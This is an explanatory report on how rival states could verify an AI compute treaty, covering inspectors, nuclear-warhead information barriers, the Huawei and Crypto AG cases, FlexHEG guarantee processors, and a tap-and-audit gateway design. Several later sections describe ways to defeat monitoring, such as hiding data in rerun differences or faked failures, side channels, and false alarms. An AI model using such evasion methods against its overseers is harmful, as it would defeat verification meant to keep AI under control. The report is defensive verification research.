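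According to Cankaya, proving that advanced silicon is free of supply-chain attacks is an unsolved problem. No one seems to have publicly reported checking a complete AI chip against its layout.

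## Relying on inspectors, and what past inspections of foreign electronics found

Before a laboratory can examine a chip, someone has to choose it and bring it in. Cryptography can't do either, and it can't show that the key behind an attestation belongs to a real chip. An inspector visiting a data centre can count the chips, choose a few hundred by rolling dice, test their keys over a cable and seal the servers before leaving. An inspector who watches new chips enrol their keys can also confirm that each registered key came from a chip rather than a laptop.

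Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal few secrets, because an inspector walking through a data centre mainly sees the layout, hardware and cables, which are what they came to check. The number of chips makes inspection difficult, and they cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. They therefore suggest one thorough check when a data centre joins the agreement. Inspectors would then return at random, after repairs, or when the inspecting state demanded to see a particular site, known in arms control as a challenge inspection.

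### What a state has to trust about its inspectors

An inspector can be a root of trust in the same sense as a chip's first program. If an inspector registers a laptop's key as a chip's, every later signature from that laptop will pass, and nothing in the attestations will show the mistake. The inspecting state relies on its inspectors in several ways:

| What the state relies on | How it could fail |
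|---|---|
| Loyalty | The operating state bribes or blackmails an inspector into registering a false key |
| Competence | The inspector overlooks a replaced seal, which a practised attacker can often fit in minutes |
| Access | The host closes off a room, or delays the visit until technicians have removed a device |
| Instruments | A rigged camera or cable tester reports a match whatever it examines |
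| Chain of custody, the record of who has held an item | Someone swaps a sampled chip on its way to the laboratory |

Restricted access can spoil an inspection even when nobody is cheating. In December 2010, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, describes the exercise, in which Britain played the host, a fictional nuclear state called Torland, and Norway played the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything.

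The hosts withheld the building's plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether a seal on a container would work, or identify possible routes for diverting nuclear material. Fire and explosives rules further cut their time in the building, and they left unsure how the work done there fitted into the dismantling process.

Britain and Norway are allies, so rivals would probably do worse. The two countries concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures before any visit. The verification protocol for the 1991 START nuclear treaty, which Harack and colleagues note ran to 500 pages, is a precedent for this amount of detail.

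Good relations between inspectors and hosts bring a different risk. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors may mistake their trust in the hosts for confidence in their own ability to catch cheating.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing its design

Inspection instruments have caused the longest-running difficulty. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads, and inspectors want to check that the containers hold real ones. A warhead's radiation could prove it, but detailed measurements would also reveal secrets about its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses the data internally and displays only "pass" or "fail".

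The host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the result is true. According to Kouzes and Fuller, the inspector must make sure that the device is assembled and works as designed, and that it has no hidden feature that would pass the wrong material. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher, said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

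Buying the device from an outside company does not solve this. If the host keeps a commercial detector in its storeroom before the visit, the inspector has to treat it as the host's device, because the host could have altered it. If the inspector brings the detector, the host has to worry that the inspector altered it. After the measurement, the host may also refuse to let the inspector take the device away to examine it, because it might still contain secret data.

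*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the main prototypes. Most of the designers promised simplicity, but nearly all the prototypes used fairly complex hardware or software.

| Prototype | What processed the data |
|---|---|
| US system built to support talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Five computers |
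| Its successor | A computer running Windows XP Embedded, with a simple 8-bit chip as the barrier |
| UK–Norway device | An 8-bit chip at 16 megahertz, with custom software |
| Princeton's first device | An 866-megahertz processor running Linux |
| Princeton's second device | A 1-megahertz processor designed in the 1970s |

Britain and Norway began designing their device together in 2007, so that neither would have to accept the other's design. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample is above an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio. In 2012, the team tested it on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014.

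The team wrote the device's software twice, in a compiled language and again in assembly code, which is much closer to the binary, to find out which was easier to authenticate. The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They were still working out how to interpret a "pass" for an unknown object in the host's own building.

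### Choosing at random between identical devices

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, address how to satisfy host and inspector at the same time. A common proposal is for one side to supply several identical devices and the other to choose among them, as with the cameras for photographing chip packages. For example, if the host brings ten devices, the inspectors might choose one at random for the measurement, take five home to dismantle and leave four as spares.

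If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 50% chance that they take it home. Rigging two would reduce the host's chance of success to about 9%, because even if the inspectors used one, they would probably find the other. Both sides would have to guard the chosen device until the measurement, since random selection doesn't prevent later changes.

Random selection works only if the inspectors would recognise a rigged device when they dismantled it. That is doubtful for advanced chips because, as Harack and colleagues point out, there is no known way to prove that two of them are identical. Random selection is therefore more useful for cables, seals and simple instruments than for AI chips.

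Other researchers have looked for ways to make rigging harder to do or easier to detect. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Helguero and Hammon propose supplying a device's hardware and firmware separately. A hardware builder who hadn't seen the firmware would find it harder to plan a hidden function that worked with it.

*Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (2025) describes a way to test the whole device at once by giving it varied physical inputs and checking its responses. In a demonstration on a radiation detector, the method detected two kinds of tampering. It would probably miss a change that only one secret input triggers, like the 128-bit firmware backdoor.

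### A processor that inspectors can check completely

For Princeton's second device, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists and researchers have photographed the chip, drawn its full circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Its age also helps because its designers could not have foreseen this use. Wheeler suggests testing compilers on old computers for the same reason.

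The device compares each warhead with a reference:

1. The two sides agree on a genuine warhead, for example one that inspectors choose at random from a missile, and the device records its gamma radiation.
2. For each later object, the device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 broad bins.
3. It compares the new counts with the reference counts and displays "pass" if the difference is below an agreed limit.

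The measure of difference is

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the new count in bin i and Tᵢ is the reference count. Here is a toy example with three bins:

| Energy | Reference | Same kind of object | Different object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 408 | 380 |
| Medium | 100 | 95 | 130 |
| High | 50 | 47 | 40 |
| **χ²** | | **0.59** | **12** |

With a limit of 5, the first object would pass and the second would fail. In the real tests, Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the pair 150 times. The χ² values clearly separated the two sets. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for engineers from both sides to read every instruction.

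The researchers did not test the device on a warhead. Not all of its hardware is old, because it needs two purpose-built expansion cards. One card contains a ready-made power supply, which the researchers suggest replacing with simpler parts. The stored reference is itself secret, so the host would have to protect it. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the processor was a genuine 6502 and not a modern imitation, perhaps by X-raying it or establishing its age.

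Old processors such as the 6502 could help with the inspectors' instruments, but not with the chips being inspected. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502.

### The source of a much-quoted finding

Cankaya quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. The link beside the quotation leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2016 MIT paper. It presents a new method for checking a warhead's structure and composition without revealing either, and is not a review, so the quoted statement looks more like part of the argument for that method than the result of a systematic survey.

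Kütt and Glaser's review of prototypes provides better support, at least for warhead inspections. They found that about thirty years of research had produced no device that both a host would allow near a secret object and an inspector would trust. Their own case for using old processors also depends on this finding, but they list the prototypes, so readers can check it.

Some researchers have responded by avoiding electronics. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles. In this type of scheme, the host secretly puts bubbles in each detector in advance, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to about the same agreed total and the counts reveal nothing about its shape. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead should produce 700 bubbles in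 a detector, the host puts in 300. Treaty inspectors can't avoid electronics this way when they are inspecting a chip.

### Britain's examination of Huawei equipment

The longest public trial of one state checking another's electronics probably took place in Banbury, England. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre there in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. British phone companies were already using Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted to know whether that was safe.

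Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, a few dozen specialists with a high level of British security clearance. They could test the equipment and read its source code. In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, the lead in senior appointments and set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. EY audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns.

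The board's early annual reports said that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018, the board lowered this to "limited assurance", and in 2019 it reported further serious problems:

- **The link between source code and equipment.** Huawei's process for building software was so inconsistent that the centre could not generally confirm that the code it had read matched the software running in British networks.
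- **Poor engineering.** One mobile base station's software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Fixing a flaw in one copy would leave it in the others.
- **Ageing components.** Some equipment relied on an outside company's operating system that would soon lose mainstream support.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, did not believe the Chinese state had caused these defects. But careless code gives any attacker more ways in and makes a deliberate flaw easier to pass off as a mistake.

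Huawei accepted that its engineering needed to improve. It said the 2018 report showed that the oversight arrangement was working as intended, and later promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software. It warned that results would take three to five years, and denied that it would ever help China spy. Huawei had a fair point about openness, since few of its competitors had given a foreign government this much access. In 2019, however, the oversight board said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete the programme.

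In July 2020, the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and the National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could manage the risk from equipment with replacement chips. The government did not say that inspectors had found a backdoor.

The conditions in Banbury were better than a treaty inspector could expect. The staff worked in Britain for years, and Huawei wanted to keep its British customers. The staff still struggled to confirm that the software they had read was the software in use. An AI treaty should therefore require from the start that inspectors can compile the firmware themselves and get a binary identical to the one in use.

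### Buying from a neutral country

States that can't inspect a rival's products may prefer to buy from a neutral supplier. For decades, more than 120 governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG in neutral Switzerland. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. The report drew on the agencies' internal histories.

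The owners had the company sell many customers machines with weakened encryption so that American and German codebreakers could read those customers' messages. Germany sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Most of the staff did not know who owned the company.

Some customers became suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina complained that its machines had exposed its messages. The company sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who suggested that the weakness was in an outdated voice scrambler and insisted that the main cipher machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from the company. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. When he later voiced his suspicions publicly, several countries suspended their contracts, but Iran did not.

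The weakness was in the designs themselves, so a buyer needed mathematicians good enough to find it, and few had them. The Soviet Union and China protected themselves by never buying from the company.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. If any treaty gave a neutral state one share of a signing key or a seat on an inspection team, the rival states would therefore have to ask who owns that state's supplier, who trained its inspectors and which intelligence services its government works with.

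The case also shows that insiders can't be relied on to expose a secret quickly. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their layers of verification because both are relatively simple and have precedents. But they say it is unclear how well either would work, since that depends on how many people know about the cheating, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

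### Who should do the inspecting

A state can examine imported equipment at home, as Britain did. Two rivals can inspect each other, or an international body can inspect both.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National inspectors at home | The state chooses the staff and can take as long as it likes | They can't see a rival's data centres |
| Bilateral inspectors | Each state relies on people it chose | Each host fears spying and can end the visits |
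| International inspectors | States outside the rivalry can rely on the results too | Some inspectors may secretly serve their own governments |
| Mixed teams | Members can catch one another lying | Each state can fully rely only on its own members |

Bilateral inspections worked for years under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to a US account in *Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015), American teams carried out 16 inspections and Russian teams 17 during nearly all of the treaty's first year. But inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

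International inspectors still come from particular countries, so they may be less neutral than they seem. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. Harack and colleagues attribute this to his fear that inspections would expose his security services to foreign powers. The fear had some basis, because American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

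Cankaya suggests that the operating state could insist on inspectors of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This would make it harder for one of them to steal secrets. The inspecting state gains less from this arrangement, because it can't count on the operating state's engineers to report their own government's cheating.

Suppose a team of four, two from each state, must unanimously approve every new chip key. To register a laptop's key, the operating state would have to corrupt or deceive both of the inspecting state's engineers. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that both would is 0.25%. The inspecting state should choose the two from different agencies and give them separate instruments, so that one dishonest superior or one rigged device can't mislead both.

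## Verification designs that need no chip trusted by both sides

Some researchers propose that each state rely only on computers it built itself to monitor AI chips, much as inspectors bring their own instruments so they don't have to trust their host's. Others think rival states could develop one monitoring chip that both would accept.

### FlexHEG's shared monitor

Petrie and colleagues propose a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which relies on a shared chip called the guarantee processor. This smaller chip sits with each AI chip in a key-erasing enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it against agreed rules and sign the result. For example, it could confirm that a training run stayed below a computation limit without revealing how much computation the run used.

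The inspecting state would no longer have to trust the AI chip's own security processors, but both states would have to accept the guarantee processor's design, the factory that made it, the enclosure and the procedure for changing its firmware. To earn that acceptance, Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting the states monitor the supply chain. Firmware changes could require signatures from several states.

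*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses how rivals might agree on a design. They could review an existing open-source one, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, but might miss a subtle, deliberately planted weakness. They could avoid this by designing a new chip together and justifying every choice to each other's engineers.

If the two sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. But both sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. The paper suggests using two nested enclosures, one made by each side.

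Locking the device also makes sabotage possible. One side could build a processor that starts giving wrong answers on a chosen date, which would shut down its rival's data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges the risk of sabotage by a single compromised processor and suggests using three, which could settle disagreements by voting.

Representatives of both sides would watch production, and the factory's equipment could require their permission before making a different chip. Laboratories would test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be only about 1% if they had altered ten, though even one altered device might be enough to smuggle out a model.

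Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would also be slow. *Technical Options* estimates that such chips would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after the chipmaker started work. A separate device added to existing chips would be faster to deploy but easier to bypass.

### The case against a shared chip

Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to processors that two rival states would both have to trust, mainly because nobody can prove that an advanced chip has no hidden flaw. The designers of warhead detectors faced the same problem.

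Even a perfect processor would depend on other chips. A device that monitors an optical fibre, for example, needs a receiver to turn light into bits, and the receiver contains its own complex signal processor. Cankaya also wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware.

In their study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues agree that states can't verify a finished advanced chip. They leave open whether states could verify one they build together, but expect chip designers, foundries and their governments to resist sharing the necessary secrets. Simpler chips are easier to inspect but slower. Harack and colleagues therefore propose narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres, along with a separate data centre that both states have verified and can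 use for confidential checks.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verifying code. Under confidential computing, both states could read a program before it ran, and attestation could then show that nobody had changed it. Each state could still hide sensitive code and data from the other. But attestation relies on a hardware key, so the states would have to verify the hardware first. Harack and colleagues warn that existing confidential computing may not withstand a state with strong cyber capabilities.

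### Separate processors that see the same data

In Cankaya's alternative, each state trusts only its own processors. Both sides' processors receive the same data, and a result leaves the data centre only if their outputs match. The parts that both states must trust contain no digital circuits.

The most important of these is the optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is two optical fibres with their glass cores fused together, so light entering one fibre leaves through both. Engineers can examine it under a microscope, and it has no transistors in which to hide a trojan.

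A one-way link has a laser but no receiver at the sending end and no laser at the receiving end, so data can travel only one way. Where one side might hide signals in the colour or timing of the light, a device belonging to the other side uses re-emission, which means it reads the data and sends it again with a new laser on a fixed schedule.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that combines these parts. Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. Simplified slightly, the two designs together would record the exchange like this:

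1. The question arrives over a fibre link that passes through the gateway. The gateway overwrites parts of the data packets that could hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. It later does the same with the model's reply.
2. The inspecting state's tap, a small device with no software, receives the traffic and hashes it in fixed groups of packets. It doesn't work out where the question or reply begins.
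3. The tap sends out only the hashes. A splitter gives the operating state a copy, which it compares with hashes it has calculated itself.
4. The operating state's re-emission device forwards the hashes. Another splitter lets the tap check that the device hasn't changed them.
5. Both states store the hashes and record when they arrived. The operating state keeps the traffic and a list of what it contains.

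The inspecting state has now learned nothing about the question, but the operating state can't later substitute a different one without changing the hash. Months afterwards, the inspecting state might pick this exchange for an audit:

1. It sends the hashes over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre.
2. The operating state supplies the question, the reply, the model and the settings it used.
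3. Each state's computer in the room checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the replies. It also checks whether the treaty allowed this use.
4. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves by re-emission, and a splitter gives it to both states.

Cankaya recommends adding a third computer to the room, one that a third party would trust. Running a large model also requires AI chips that are too complex for either state to trust fully. Each state's simple, trusted computer would therefore give an AI chip the question but withhold the original reply, so that a compromised chip couldn't copy it.

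Some parts of a packet have to be random for security, so the gateway can't set them to zero. Instead, the two states choose these values together. Each picks a number, and they combine the two by writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Each state commits to its number before seeing the other's, as when two states create a key together.

### What each state has to trust

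| Part of the system | Who relies on it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and one of the audit computers | The inspecting state | Its own engineers built them honestly, and nobody has altered them since |
| Re-emission devices for outgoing hashes and verdicts, and another audit computer | The operating state | The same, for its own engineers |
| Splitters, one-way links, cables and enclosures | Both | Inspectors from both sides can examine them and take some to a laboratory |
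| Guards, cameras and sensors | Both | Nobody adds a device, moves a cable or sends data by another route |

A stolen device key would do much less damage here than under chip attestation, because the evidence comes from the traffic rather than the AI chip's signature. The design also doesn't require special trust in the chip's maker.

But the inspecting state's taps would spend years in a building that the operating state controls. If that state could open a tap and make it send false hashes, the records would be worthless. Cankaya points out that switching the tap off would be noticed, so an attacker would have to make it produce hashes that passed later audits. The guards must prevent this, so they take on much of the responsibility that attestation places on the chipmaker.

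### When the results don't match

If the operating state can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the audit. Other failures are harder to interpret. A rerun may give a different reply because the operating state lied about the model, the software has a bug, or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If the audit computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the states have to investigate.

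Cankaya expects random audits to deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, since one detection could expose it. The two states would first test the system to learn which false alarms were common, then agree on how to investigate new ones. Cankaya does not specify how the investigation would work, which is partly a political matter.

When Cankaya posted a draft on the online forum LessWrong in 2026, readers thought the design had a serious gap. It would use AI programs to judge whether a model's output showed a forbidden use, and these programs make mistakes. One commenter argued that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. If the states audited a million computations a day and the programs wrongly flagged 0.1%, inspectors would face 1,000 false alarms daily.

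The objection is strong for rules about how people use a model, because applying those rules requires judgement. It is weaker for a rule that allows only approved models, since a rerun can test whether an approved model produced a given reply. Two states could start with that narrower rule.

A blocked verdict can also leak information. The inspecting state can program its audit computer to give a wrong answer if it detects a certain secret, and the missing verdict then passes one bit to that state's government. Cankaya proposes limiting the number of such faults and investigating any excess.

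The limit would have to be strict because the choice of which audit to disrupt also carries information. With 1,024 audits a day, disrupting one of them each day could convey ten bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 26 days. Releasing a single combined verdict each day would reduce this to one bit a day, but inspectors would learn less about where a problem lay.

The operating state could signal in the other direction by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 unexpected failures a day. By choosing where each interrupted reply stopped, the state could send out about 1,000 bits a day, far too few to transmit a model.

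### Repeating a computation exactly

The operating state can hide much more data in the words of a reply. If auditors tolerate small differences between the original reply and the rerun, the state can use those differences to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). If the state controlled every reply from 200,000 busy GPUs, it could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

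The solution is to make the rerun match exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which the chip rounds to 1,010. The auditors therefore need to repeat the additions in the original order.

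One LessWrong commenter doubted this was practical, because a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent a match. Making every system repeatable could be so expensive that companies would move their work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common software for running trained models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this for two widely used programs, if auditors have the right information about the original run and the software avoids certain operations whose order can vary.

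The commenter accepted this for running models but said training was harder. Cankaya also considers the two very different, and suggests starting with trained models and examining finished ones until training verification is ready. This approach would be significantly limited for a treaty on training, because examining a finished model may not reveal how much computation went into it.

Training that spans several data centres would be even harder to monitor, because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data. Cankaya told another commenter that very large single sites would probably make such training unnecessary, and that inspectors could otherwise sample the links at random. Harack and colleagues instead assume that developers can split training across sites with little loss of efficiency. A treaty should probably assume the same, because a state that wanted to avoid monitoring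 would have a reason to spread out its training even if doing so made it less efficient.

### Guards, walls and parts nobody has built

The taps are useful only if data can't go around them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that even if inspectors had tapped every optical fibre, someone could smuggle data out of the servers by radio, by sound or through the power lines. Cankaya would use filters, shielding and jamming to limit these channels to less than about 1,000 bits a second, because blocking them completely is much harder.

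At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out of the building. But a 1,000-character message would take only eight seconds, so the limit would not stop a state from running a forbidden model inside and sending out short answers.

The sealed room needs stricter protection because the inspecting state's computer handles the operating state's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, so guarding it closely is more realistic than sealing a whole data centre. But every monitored site could need its own room unless the operating state agreed to send its confidential data to a shared one.

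Nobody has demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from packets at full speed, but it used a programmable switch, which would be hard to protect from supply-chain attacks. Cankaya says that nobody has built a version with fixed logic, and lists basic open questions, such as how to install and power the taps securely and how a tap could safely raise an alarm.

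Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, which seems plausible because most of the parts are already on sale. Finding out whether the whole system could resist attack by a state would take longer, and attackers could practise in secret on copies of the equipment.

### What zero-knowledge proofs would replace

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operating state could prove that a particular model produced a given reply to a given question while keeping the model's details secret. The inspecting state could check the proof on its own computer.

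Cankaya regards this as a possible replacement for the sealed room. The inspecting state's computers would no longer handle the operating state's secrets, so deliberate faults in those computers could not leak them. The proof also doesn't depend on which chip produced it, so neither state would have to trust the other's hardware to check the calculation.

The main obstacle is the computing time needed for each proof. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, a rate of about 108 proofs a day. Proving only a random sample of requests reduces the computing needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If every proof passed, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the declared requests broke the rule being tested. A model 100 times larger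 might need ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance.

These systems work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding in such a proof for a large model. Most also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. As with proofs about firmware, the states would have to choose the right statement to prove, since an approved model can still write a harmful reply.

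Above all, a proof about one computation does not cover computations that the operating state never declared. The taps and guards would still have to detect traffic missing from the state's records. They might miss a forbidden computation that sent nothing out, so Cankaya suggests sometimes filling a server's memory with random data, which would overwrite hidden results, and then testing samples of that data. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their storage drives.

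None of these checks would cover a data centre the inspecting state didn't know about. A LessWrong commenter said the design needed at least a chip-tracking system that both sides trusted. Cankaya agreed, but considered that problem outside the design's scope and more political than technical.
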